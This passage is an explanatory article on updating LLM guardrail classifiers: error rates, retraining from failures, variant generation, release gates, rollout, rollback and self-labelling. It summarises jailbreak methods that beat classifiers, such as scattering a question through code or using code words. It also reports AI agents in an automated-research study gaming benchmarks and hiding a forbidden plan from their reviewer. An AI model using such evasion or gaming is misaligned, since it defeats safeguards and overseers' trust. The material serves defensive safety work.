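# From failed safety tests to retrained guardrails: release gates, version comparison and rollback

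## Guardrail models and how they are updated

A guardrail model is a classifier that labels requests or answers as allowed or harmful. It is separate from the main model, the large language model that writes the answers. Developers train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, wordings that get round the refusals. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training has no backup when a jailbreak defeats it. A guardrail adds a second check, which companies use to block help with weapons or cyberattacks, and also for more ordinary purposes, such as stopping a ride-booking assistant from giving medical advice.

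Guardrails let some harmful material through and block some harmless material. Developers learn of these mistakes from safety tests, live traffic and red teams, who attack a system to find its weak points. They can then turn the mistakes into training data, retrain the classifier and deploy the new version, sometimes within a day. A classifier retrained to block a new attack may also block harmless requests that resemble it, so developers test each new version before release and keep a way to roll it back.

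### Where a guardrail sits

The simplest place for a guardrail is in front of the main model. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail that screens each prompt before the main model processes it, with a time limit that is typically under 50 milliseconds. If the guardrail blocks the prompt, the main model does not run. However, a guardrail in this position can miss requests that look harmless until the main model answers them.

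A guardrail can also check the main model's answer, and many systems check both the request and the answer. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Uber, where the same classifier checks each request before it reaches the company's AI agent and each reply before it reaches the customer. Because the customer waits for both checks, the team set a limit of 100 milliseconds for nine out of ten calls.

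Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could defeat a pair of classifiers at Anthropic, one for requests and one for answers. Some attackers split a harmful question into pieces, scattered them through a block of computer code and asked the main model to reassemble them. Others had the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, which were hard to detect from the answer alone. The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request while the main model is still writing. Red-teamers found 2serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, about half the rate for the old pair, which had 13 in 695,000. The comparison is uncertain because 2 is such a small count, and the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing.

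To reduce computation, the same team first screens traffic with a linear probe, a classifier that uses a simple formula to compute a score from the main model's internal activations. Activations are the numbers the model produces as it generates each word. Only about 5.5% of traffic then goes on to a larger classifier, which needs much more computation. However, a probe fits the activations of one particular main model, so a new main model needs a new probe.

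Responses to a hit also vary. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for one kind of harm, and a hit can add instructions to the main model's prompt instead of stopping the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, one of the company's main models, a hit from the biology classifier sends the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When counting errors, this fallback is a block, because the user didn't get an answer from the model they asked for.

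### Counting the errors

Most guardrails compute a score for how harmful an item seems and block the item if the score reaches a fixed value, the decision threshold. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), for instance, the guardrail blocks a request *x* when its harmfulness score *p(x)* is at least 0.50. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests and blocks more harmless ones. Five quantities describe the result:

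- Miss rate: harmful items let through, divided by all harmful items (also the false negative rate).
- False-block rate: harmless items blocked, divided by all harmless items (also the false positive rate).
- Precision: harmful items blocked, divided by all items blocked.
- Recall: harmful items blocked, divided by all harmful items, which equals 1 minus the miss rate.
- F1 score: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), on a scale here from 0 to 100. It is high only when precision and recall are both high.

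When harmful requests are rare, as they are in most live traffic, even a guardrail with a low false-block rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. If a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, a guardrail with a miss rate of 2% and a false-block rate of 0.1% will block about 980 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
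|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |

The guardrail misses 20 harmful requests and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 980 ÷ 10,979, or about 9%, so roughly ten of every eleven requests it blocks are harmless. If the false-block rate doubles to 0.2%, the guardrail blocks another 10,000 harmless requests every day and precision falls below 5%. Halving the miss rate, by contrast, catches ten more harmful requests.

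A new version that halves the misses and doubles the false blocks would therefore catch ten more harmful requests but wrongly block 10,000 more users. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. It plainly isn't for insults, but a developer may well accept it for biological weapons. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

The F1 score hides much of this, because harmful items usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of live traffic. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the guardrail in the example would make one false block and have an F1 of about 99, compared with 16 on the live traffic. Even on a test set, a guardrail can have a respectable F1 and an unusable false-block rate. Ming and colleagues tested a commercial guardrail on role-play jailbreaks and harmless role-play requests. It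 scored an F1 of 84 and caught 97% of the harmful requests, but it also blocked 67% of the harmless ones.

A guardrail's miss rate and false-block rate depend on what it is tested on. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measured Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of attacks that try to slip instructions to an AI agent. It missed more of the attacks because the categories of harm it was built around only partly cover what agents do wrong. The false-block rate was 9% in the first test and nearly the same in the second. Some harmless requests are also more likely to be blocked than others. *COGNIT-Guard* reports that a classifier not trained for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance, apparently because they contained alarming keywords.

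### New weights, a new threshold or a new policy

Developers can retrain a guardrail much more often than a main model, mainly because it is smaller. Typical guardrails have 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, according to Ming and colleagues, whose own has 1.7 billion and takes about six hours to retrain on eight GPUs. A guardrail also has a narrow task. It produces little more than a verdict, so the developer can concentrate on whether the verdicts have improved. Retraining a main model can disturb anything it does, from arithmetic to tone, so the developer has to check all of it.

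Retraining changes a classifier's weights (its parameters), and so changes how it scores every request. Anthropic did this twice for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, first to tighten a safeguard and then to loosen one. In June, researchers at Amazon reported a way of getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. In August, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. Staff rewrote its constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use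 research biology, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection was lost.

Moving the threshold is quicker because the weights don't change. Developers often choose a threshold based on how many false blocks they will tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI systems. A system can also have two thresholds. In one setup described in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, the guardrail blocks requests that score 0.90 or more and passes those that score below 0.30. For requests in between, the main model writes an answer and the guardrail judges that answer. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin" and can widen for a riskier model.

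Changing the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. If a nurse's question and a poisoner's question get the same score, no threshold will separate them, and the developer needs to retrain the classifier. The developer then needs to recheck the threshold, because the retrained classifier may score the same request differently.

The third kind of change is to a rule or policy text, and it works when the guardrail takes the policy as part of its input. A conventional classifier instead learns from thousands of examples that people labelled under the policy, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that take a policy and a piece of content together and reason about whether the policy forbids the content. A developer can change the verdicts by editing the policy. OpenAI says that with a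 similar internal tool it can update policies in less time than retraining would take. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning over every item takes a lot of time and compute. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the reasoning model then assesses.

Uber's guardrail relies mainly on written policies that list what each agent may do. After studying the guardrail's errors, Pal and colleagues reworded such a list once. On their own, largely synthetic benchmark, the miss rate fell from 9.9% to 4.7%, while the false-block rate stayed at about 3.6%. Misses here include harmless requests outside the agent's job that the guardrail let through. Adding a list of forbidden requests then cut the miss rate to 2.0% but raised the false-block rate to 8.2%. Editing a few lines of policy can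 do as much damage as a bad retraining, so it needs the same checks.

### The update cycle

Customers of the security company Sangfor help find failures in its guardrail. Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank that notices the guardrail on its chatbot letting through requests for help with gambling. Someone must then confirm the failure, because a wrong label would train the classifier to make errors. At Sangfor, a team of in-house defenders does this. At Uber, a stronger model first judges doubtful cases without knowing the guardrail's verdict. Reviewers then decide the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

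Once the failure is confirmed, the developer makes training data. A few dozen real examples are seldom enough, so a language model writes many more like them (variant generation), along with harmless requests on the same subject, such as questions about how to stop gambling. The developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged data and tests the new version on the new failure, older attacks and ordinary harmless traffic. The tests on old material are meant to find regressions, which are cases the new version handles worse than the previous one. Pal and colleagues keep the examples that prompted a change separate from those used to judge it, and keep all variants of one attack in the same set. Otherwise, a new version could pass because it had trained on the test examples or close variants of them.

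The version then goes through a release gate, a test whose result can block its release. At Uber, someone who did not write the change must also approve every activation.

A version that passes the gate can first be run in shadow, scoring live traffic without acting on it while the old version continues to make the decisions. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way from the start of December 2025 to the start of January 2026 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the refusal rate is a close upper bound on the false-block rate, but the developer can learn almost nothing from it about the harmful queries the new version misses. Comparing the two versions' verdicts has a similar limit. Pal and colleagues warn that a disagreement marks a case worth examining, but that either version may be wrong.

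A staged rollout follows, in which the new version makes the decisions for a small share of traffic and the developer widens the share only if monitoring finds no problems. A small rollout is good at detecting that a guardrail has become too strict, but poor at detecting that it has become too lax. In the earlier example, one per cent of the 10 million daily requests is 100,000, of which about 10 are harmful. If the false-block rate doubles, daily blocks on that share rise from about 110 to about 210, and anyone watching the count will notice by the next morning. If the miss rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the new version lets through one extra harmful request every five days, which nobody will know about unless someone finds and labels it.

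Finding a guardrail's misses requires a second check of the traffic it let through. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes one such check, in which Anthropic's main model writes a short assessment after each answer of whether the conversation involved harmful activity. On Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. If that rate means 1% of harmless conversations, a service with 10 million conversations a day would get about 100,000 false flags a day. That would be too many for a guardrail that blocks conversations, but these assessments only mark them for later review.

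If monitoring shows that the new version is worse, the developer can roll back, returning live traffic to an earlier version. Uber keeps each released policy as a fixed copy that later edits cannot change, so that it can be restored in a rollback. If the new version performs well, it becomes the one that the next candidate has to beat. There will usually be a next candidate because the requests or attacks that a guardrail meets change over time, which is known as drift.

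## Turning a failure into training data

An evaluation failure occurs when a guardrail's verdict differs from a test item's label or a reviewer's judgement. The guardrail may have let something harmful through or blocked something harmless. Developers shouldn't retrain on every failure, because sometimes the label is wrong and sometimes nobody has decided what the right verdict is.

### True misses and other failures

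In a true miss, the guardrail let through a request that was correctly labeled as harmful under the policy. Retraining can help here. A wrong label looks the same in a test report, but retraining on it makes the guardrail worse.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers. The company paid outsiders to extract answers to ten forbidden questions, and a language model graded each answer against a list of expected details. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading more than any weakness in the classifiers, for instance with answers so long that they gained points through sheer volume. The team believes many of these answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. A developer who labelled them all as harmful would teach the classifier to block long technical answers.

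In one report from the same test, the classifier flagged the answers, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) reach the user after the flag. This made it look as if the whole system had been beaten, but retraining would not have fixed the error.

Pal and colleagues tested Uber's guardrail on 180 messages that each combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one, a case where the right policy is disputed. The guardrail blocked 92% of them, or about 166. If the policy is to allow any message that contains a legitimate request, all of those blocks are mistakes, and the false-block rate on the whole benchmark is 17.1%. If the policy is to block any message with a forbidden part, the guardrail made 14 mistakes on these messages, and the false-block rate is 3.6%. The guardrail's verdicts are the same in both cases, so someone has to settle the policy before these messages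 can be labeled.

Some failures are partly random. A main model usually words its answer differently each time, so a guardrail that checks answers may catch a harmful one on the first run and miss it on the second. Repeating the failing case several times shows whether the failure is stable. A miss that happens one time in ten still matters, because an attacker can try again. The total number of misses also varies between samples. A guardrail with a true miss rate of 2% will miss five or more harmful requests in a fresh sample of 100 about one time in twenty, so a rise from two misses to five is weak evidence that the guardrail has got worse.

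### What to record

To tell these cases apart, a developer needs a record of what the guardrail received and what it did. For every interaction, Uber's system logs the decision, the agent involved, whether the guardrail was checking a request or a reply, the policy version, the response time and the final outcome. The policy version matters because a verdict that looks wrong today may have been right under the policy in force at the time.

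To retrain the guardrail on a failed case, the developer needs the full text, including earlier turns of the conversation if the guardrail used them, as well as the label, who assigned it and where the case came from. The guardrail's score is also useful. If a harmful request scored 0.48 against a threshold of 0.50, lowering the threshold slightly might be enough, but if it scored 0.02, the classifier hasn't learned to recognise that kind of request.

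Keeping the full text is awkward because it consists of users' conversations. Uber leaves raw text out of its routine metrics and keeps only a sample for debugging and refinement. It redacts the sample, restricts access to it and limits how long it is kept. Sharma and colleagues collected their pool of harmless examples from contractors rather than from production traffic. Pal and colleagues track where each example came from and limit how many can come from one source, so that a single user can't dominate the data, either by accident or to poison it.

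### Writing variants of an observed failure

If the developer adds a single confirmed miss to the training data, the classifier may learn the trick that got the request through, but it may just as well learn the request's subject, its length or an unusual word in it. In that case, it could block that exact request and still miss the same trick applied to another subject.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced variant generation as a remedy, which they called "jailbreak proliferation". They gave a language model an observed attack and asked it to summarise the strategy, then write a new attack in the same style with a different harmful goal. They generated 1,000 variants for each strategy. Because the goals differ between variants, training pushes the classifier away from learning the subject and towards learning the strategy.

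To test the method, the team took six attack strategies and built three sets of attacks: one for training, one for testing on the same kind of attack, and one for testing on modified versions that the defences had never encountered. Each set used 100 harmful goals, and no goal appeared in more than one set. The attacks targeted three main models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In front of each, Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's guardrail, screened the requests. Peng and colleagues compared five defences, all of which used the generated variants:

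- fine-tuning (further training) of Llama Guard 2 on the observed attacks, their variants and harmless requests;
- text-matching patterns that a language model wrote and refined;
- a simple classifier trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning;
- the five most similar known attacks, placed in the guardrail's prompt as examples;
- a protective instruction added to the end of every user's request.

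If fine-tuning simply raised all the scores, the guardrail would block more attacks without getting better at detecting them. Peng and colleagues therefore reset the threshold after fine-tuning to keep the refusal rate the same as in the original system.

Fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same kind of attack and 93.6% on modified versions. The text-matching patterns cut the success rate more than 15-fold on the same kind of attack, but lost much more of their effect on modified versions than fine-tuning did.

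The effect on false blocks is less certain. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the team measured them on WildChat, the collection of chats that also supplied the harmless training examples. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that part of the good result probably comes from the guardrail adapting to WildChat. A guardrail fine-tuned the same way could block more harmless requests in a bank's or a hospital's traffic. The modified attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can probe the retrained guardrail and adjust. The team mentions this possibility but didn't test it.

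Peng and colleagues tested how many variants a developer needs and how good the model that writes them must be, again with one observed attack per strategy. For the comparison without variants, they repeated the observed attack until the dataset was as large as the one with 1,000 variants, so the two datasets differed in variety but not in size. Across both test sets, 12% of attacks succeeded against the guardrail trained on repeats and about 1.3% against the one trained on 1,000 variants. The models that wrote the variants ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Going from the weakest to the strongest cut attack success by only about 40%, and a stronger model didn't always give a better result.

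A developer on a limited budget should therefore generate plenty of variants before paying for a larger model to write them. The comparison somewhat favours quantity, because the quantity test starts from no variants, while even the weakest model in the other test was writing some. More variants roughly halved attack success for the text-matching patterns and the embedding classifier, but barely helped the protective instruction. Sangfor also expands its confirmed failures with generated examples before it retrains its commercial guardrail.

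A model's safety training can make it refuse to generate attack examples. When Pal and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write attacks for Uber's benchmark, it refused, so they filled in templates instead. Anthropic's researchers can use an internal model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, but most guardrail developers don't have one.

### Generating data from a written policy

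Variant generation starts from a failure that someone has already observed. Sharma and colleagues start from a written policy, a constitution like the one that Anthropic later rewrote for Fable 5's biology classifier. In their example for chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The team turns these categories into training data in several steps:

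1. A language model without training to refuse writes requests that cover every category.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each request.
3. Another language model removes any refusals that have slipped in, since a refusal isn't an example of harmful content.
4. The team multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques.
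5. A language model writes further attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and the team adds a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers.

When a failure exposes a gap in the policy, the developer adds or rewrites a category and regenerates the data to cover the whole category, including requests that no user has yet made. This suits a guardrail that hasn't learned to block a subject, while training on variants of an observed attack suits one that blocks the subject but misses requests disguised in a new way. Sharma and colleagues combine the two methods by applying disguises to the requests they generate from the policy. In their experiments, more training data and a wider range of disguises generally made the classifiers more robust, consistent with Peng and colleagues' findings.

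With classifiers trained this way, the system blocked 95% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the main model alone. All of these attempts used disguises that the team had left out of the training data, so the classifiers could not have relied on recognising familiar ones.

Better data can't repair every failure. Cunningham and colleagues generated their training data in the same way for the newer system, but more examples would not have helped a classifier that sees only the answer work out what "food flavorings" stood for. The exchange classifier that replaced it needed no special training, because it was the request classifier run on the request and answer together. Before generating thousands of examples, a developer should check that a person could reach the right verdict from the same input as the guardrail.

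### Harmless look-alikes

Both methods produce large numbers of harmful examples, and a classifier trained on those alone will tend to block too much. Suppose a guardrail misses requests for help with secretly tracking a partner's phone. The developer generates 1,000 variants, all labeled "harmful" and all mentioning a phone's location. The classifier can do well in training by blocking any mention of a phone's location. It would then block a parent looking for a lost phone and someone who is afraid that a partner is tracking them.

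The developer therefore needs harmless look-alikes, requests that resemble the harmful ones but are acceptable under the policy. Some should share the harmful requests' subject, like the parent's question, and others should share their style. If the attack was a role-play, the data should include role-plays with innocent content, or the classifier may learn to block all role-play. Ordinary traffic contains too few look-alikes to teach the distinction, so a language model has to write them. Their labels need particular care, because a generated request that is harmful but labelled harmless will teach the classifier to let attacks through.

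Sharma and colleagues regard the half of their policy that describes harmless content as essential for limiting false blocks. The first version of their system, which they had tuned heavily towards catching attacks, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. They then greatly expanded the harmless categories, widened the range of disguises in the training data and reset the thresholds. A new system for the same subject area refused about 1.7%. Because they made these changes together, the whole drop can't be attributed to the harmless categories.

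An average over all traffic can hide the problem. The team's separate classifiers for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points overall, but the increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their linear probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. They suggest generating examples aimed at the boundary between harmless and harmful scientific requests as future work. To find out whether training on look-alikes has worked, a developer has to test on other look-alikes, because general traffic contains too few to show a difference.

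### Keeping the test separate

Once a test's failed requests have been used for training, the test no longer gives a fair estimate of the guardrail's miss rate. For example, a guardrail might miss 20 of the 200 harmful requests in a test, or 10%. After the developer retrains it on those 20 and their variants, the new version might catch all 200 but still miss 14 of 200 new requests of the same kinds, or 7%. The old test would then show an improvement of ten percentage points, when the guardrail had improved by only three.

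The old cases are still worth keeping to check that later versions still handle them correctly. To estimate the miss rate, the developer needs cases that weren't used in training.

Attack variants make it harder to keep test data separate from training data. If a developer generates 1,000 variants of one attack and sets aside a random 200 for testing, each of the 200 will closely resemble examples in the training data. Pal and colleagues therefore keep variants of one attack in the same pool, along with near-duplicates and related conversations. They divide their examples before anyone starts work on a change. Staff and software can study the discovery pool for errors and use it to propose changes, but they use the three held-out pools only to judge the result. The first held-out pool contains clear-cut cases chosen by hand, the second contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, and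 the third is a sample of live traffic.

Their published benchmark result shows how easily the two uses mix. They found the rewording that roughly halved the miss rate by studying errors on the same benchmark they used to measure the improvement. They also checked the gain on held-out examples.

Cunningham and colleagues split their data by person, comparing classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training. This is sensible because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other even when the wording differs. But when the team combined two classifiers, they chose the weighting that gave the best result on this same test set, which makes the combined score slightly too favourable. The effect is probably small, since equal weights did nearly as well for the best combination. Even without such tuning, a held-out set becomes a less reliable test as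 developers use it to judge successive versions.

### Repairing the main model instead

Developers can also train the main model on its failures. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in rounds. Automated red-teaming tools attack the model, and the successful attacks become training material. An AI agent then tries combinations of attack data and training methods in small pilot runs and develops the best ones at full scale. The training data can include examples from earlier safety training and general tasks, so that the model doesn't lose what it already does well.

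A new version must be safer than the current one, and it must follow instructions and answer harmless requests about as well as the original model did. If it refuses too many harmless requests, the system adds training examples that make harmless requests in the same style as the attack. Among the versions that pass, the safest becomes the starting point for the next round. If none passes, the process stops. The four models in the study each completed between one and three successful rounds before this happened.

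The table gives percentage scores before and after the repairs. The models weren't trained on the kind of attack used here, in which an AI attacker adapts over several turns of conversation. The science test is GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Main model | Unseen attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5 → 17.0 | 96.0 → 98.8 | 83.8 → 86.9 |
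| Ministral-3-14B | 100 → 27.7 | 96.0 → 93.2 | 71.2 → 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7 → 37.7 | 96.4 → 98.4 | 87.4 → 88.4 |
| Safin-1 | 64.8 → 43.4 | 88.4 → 85.6 | 72.2 → 73.7 |

All four models became much safer, but on average 31% of these attacks still succeeded. Ministral lost five points on the science test. The release gate didn't test scientific knowledge, so it couldn't have stopped this. The scores come from single runs and some of the small changes may be noise, but Ministral also lost three points on a broader knowledge test.

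Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents at Anthropic more freedom. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, invented training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. They tried each method on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Three to five benchmarks measured each kind of failure, and the score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

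share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to succeed. The team also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

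The top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on another benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. Similarly, a guardrail learns little from a single example. The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures they tackled. But the comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

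Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, an agent wrote training data that imitated the benchmark, or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. An automated system for repairing guardrails could cheat in the same ways, which is a good reason to deny it access to the held-out pool.

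Researchers already know how to measure the ten failures. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about work that is harder to check, where automated research could look convincing but contain a serious error that nobody notices, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe.

A guardrail is simpler to repair than the main model. A missed request becomes usable training data once someone labels it correctly. To train the main model on the same request, the developer also needs a better answer or a way to reward better answers. In the Anthropic study, 74% of the methods used the small model's own outputs for this, because the rules forbade copying from a stronger model. A guardrail also has a threshold, which Peng and colleagues could reset after retraining to hold refusals steady. The main model has no such setting, so when it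 starts refusing harmless requests, Zheng and colleagues have to change the training data and train it again.

A repair to a main model may also fail to carry over to new settings. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a main model on successful attacks and found that the improvement didn't transfer reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason they built separate classifiers. Zheng and colleagues got more encouraging results, but even after a successful repair, the guardrail team may have to retrain any probe it fitted to the old model's activations.

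## Who labels new traffic, and how often to retrain

Live traffic arrives without labels, so most of a guardrail's failures go unnoticed. To keep the guardrail up to date as requests and attacks change, a developer needs labels for at least some of that traffic. These labels can come from people, another model or the guardrail itself.

### Three sources of labels

People who know the policy usually give the best labels, but they are slow. If a service receives 10 million requests a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, labelling one day's traffic would take more than 10,000 people a full working day, so people can label only a small sample.

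Human labels can also be unsuitable because the labeller was answering a different question. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) reused 2,674 prompts that earlier researchers had marked as jailbreaks but hadn't collected to train a detector. They wanted universal jailbreaks, wordings that work with any harmful question, and found only about 900. Many of the others were role-plays written to produce explicit stories, and some were harmful questions with no jailbreak.

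Another model can label far more traffic for less money. It can be larger and slower than the guardrail, because no user is waiting for its verdict. But it tends to make the same mistake every time. Piet and colleagues had a language model answer a set of ordinary chat requests, then ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the answers. They read the roughly 1,200 requests whose answers the tool flagged and found only 54 jailbreaks. Some of the other answers may have been harmful, since models sometimes answer a harmful question without a jailbreak. But the tool also flagged harmless text, sometimes where the request contained words like "wound" or "abuse", and a classifier trained on its labels could learn to do the same. The guardrail and the model that checks it can both make this kind of mistake, which is a good reason to have people review some cases where the two agree, as Pal and colleagues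 do.

Self-labelling takes little extra work because the guardrail has already classified every request. The developer retrains it on those classifications as if they were correct. The guardrail may therefore learn its own mistakes, since missed attacks are labelled harmless in the training data and wrongly blocked requests are labelled harmful.

A classifier can learn from its own labels when attacks change gradually. Suppose a new jailbreak combines a familiar opening with an unfamiliar ending. The classifier recognises the opening and labels the whole prompt as harmful. After retraining on that prompt, it can also recognise the ending in later attacks without the opening.

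### A detector retrained on its own verdicts

Piet and colleagues tested this on about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month's data, using correct labels, and then compared three ways of continuing. They left the first detector unchanged. They retrained the second every week on all the data so far, with correct labels. The third was self-labelling. Each week's version labelled the next week's requests, and the team added these to the training data and retrained the detector.

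The fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, which is direct evidence that the attacks in this dataset drifted. Over the whole period, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks at a false-block rate of 0.1%. The self-labelling detector caught 99.7%, the same share as the detector retrained on correct labels. Its result hardly varied across ten runs of the comparison.

The result is impressive, but self-labelling is easier on this dataset than it would be on live traffic. About one request in six in the dataset is a jailbreak. At its error rates, the detector would label about 3,890 real jailbreaks and 20 harmless requests as harmful, so nearly all of those labels would be right. In the earlier example of live traffic, about ten of every eleven blocked requests were harmless. Retraining on those labels would mostly teach the guardrail to repeat its false blocks. Keeping only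 the highest-scoring requests might help, but it would also remove the less familiar attacks that the guardrail most needs to learn.

The dates are also partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 wordings on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the prompts that worked. For each day, the team drew ten of these wordings, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and combined each with a harmful question. Each wording therefore appeared about 40 times on average, which gave the detector many chances to learn it.

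All the attacks were single messages that people wrote without trying to evade this detector. An attacker who reworded a prompt until it got through would cause faster drift, and every successful prompt would enter the training data labelled as harmless. The results are good evidence that self-labelling can follow the slow spread of popular jailbreaks in 2023, but little evidence of how it would handle a determined attacker in 2026.

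### When self-labelling failed

Piet and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the method fails. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks caught. The false-block rate differs between rows, so the percentages are best compared within each row.

| First labelled data and retraining | False-block rate | Fixed | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, then weekly | 0.1% | 95.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
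| One week, then weekly | 0.3% | 95.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| One week, then monthly | 0.3% | 95.5 | 95.6 | 99.8 |
| One week, then every two months | 0.3% | 95.5 | 95.5 | 99.6 |
| One month, then weekly on the least certain half | 1% | 98.0 | 97.8 | not tested |
| One month, then weekly, with a model a third the size | 1% | 93.5 | 94.6 | 99.7 |
| One month, then weekly, training only a new output layer | 1% | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.9 |

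With only one week of labelled data, the first classifier makes more mistakes, and these go into the training data for every later version. The detector that labelled its own training data could no longer reach a false-block rate of 0.1%. When it was given correct labels after the same one-week start, it reached 99.8%, so the later labels caused the problem.

Longer intervals between retraining caused more labeling errors, because the old classifier had to label traffic that had drifted further from what it learned. After a one-week start, a detector that retrained on its own labels every two months did no better than one that never retrained. A one-month start made longer intervals workable, and monthly retraining then did as well as weekly retraining on the last month of data, at 99.7%.

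The team then tried to save computing by retraining only on the requests the classifier was least sure about. This method makes good use of people's time when they supply the labels, but when the classifier supplies them, the method selects the labels most likely to be wrong and discards the reliable ones. Retraining on the least certain tenth cut the catch rate to 96.8%, compared with 98.0% without retraining.

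The last two rows show that the cheaper models could learn the task well from correct labels. They failed because they labelled the new traffic less accurately. Results outside the first row come from single runs, and the fixed detector's results varied by about two points when the team repeated the main experiment. The small differences between "fixed" and "own labels" may be noise, but the gap to correct labels appears every time and is usually larger.

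The detector did worst on attacks of a wholly new kind. The team tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two methods in which a program searches for text that defeats a model's safety training. Of the attacks that drew a harmful answer, it caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. If these attacks had appeared in live traffic, self-labelling would have added most of them to the training data as harmless, and the next version might have been even more likely to let them through.

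With correct labels, retraining every two months instead of every week made results only 0.2 percentage points worse. A developer who can afford some human review should probably spend the money on better labels before retraining more often, especially since each retraining risks releasing a worse version. Real attacks may change faster than those in this dataset, so the developer also needs a regular sample of recent, correctly labelled attacks to check whether the interval is still short enough.

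### Finding new attacks by what they do

To catch attacks that look like nothing in the training data, Piet and colleagues built a second system, which they call active monitoring. It relies on the fact that a universal jailbreak works with many different harmful questions:

1. A moderation tool checks the main model's answer, and the system continues only if the answer is harmful.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question.
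3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model.
4. If the test model's answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt as a jailbreak.

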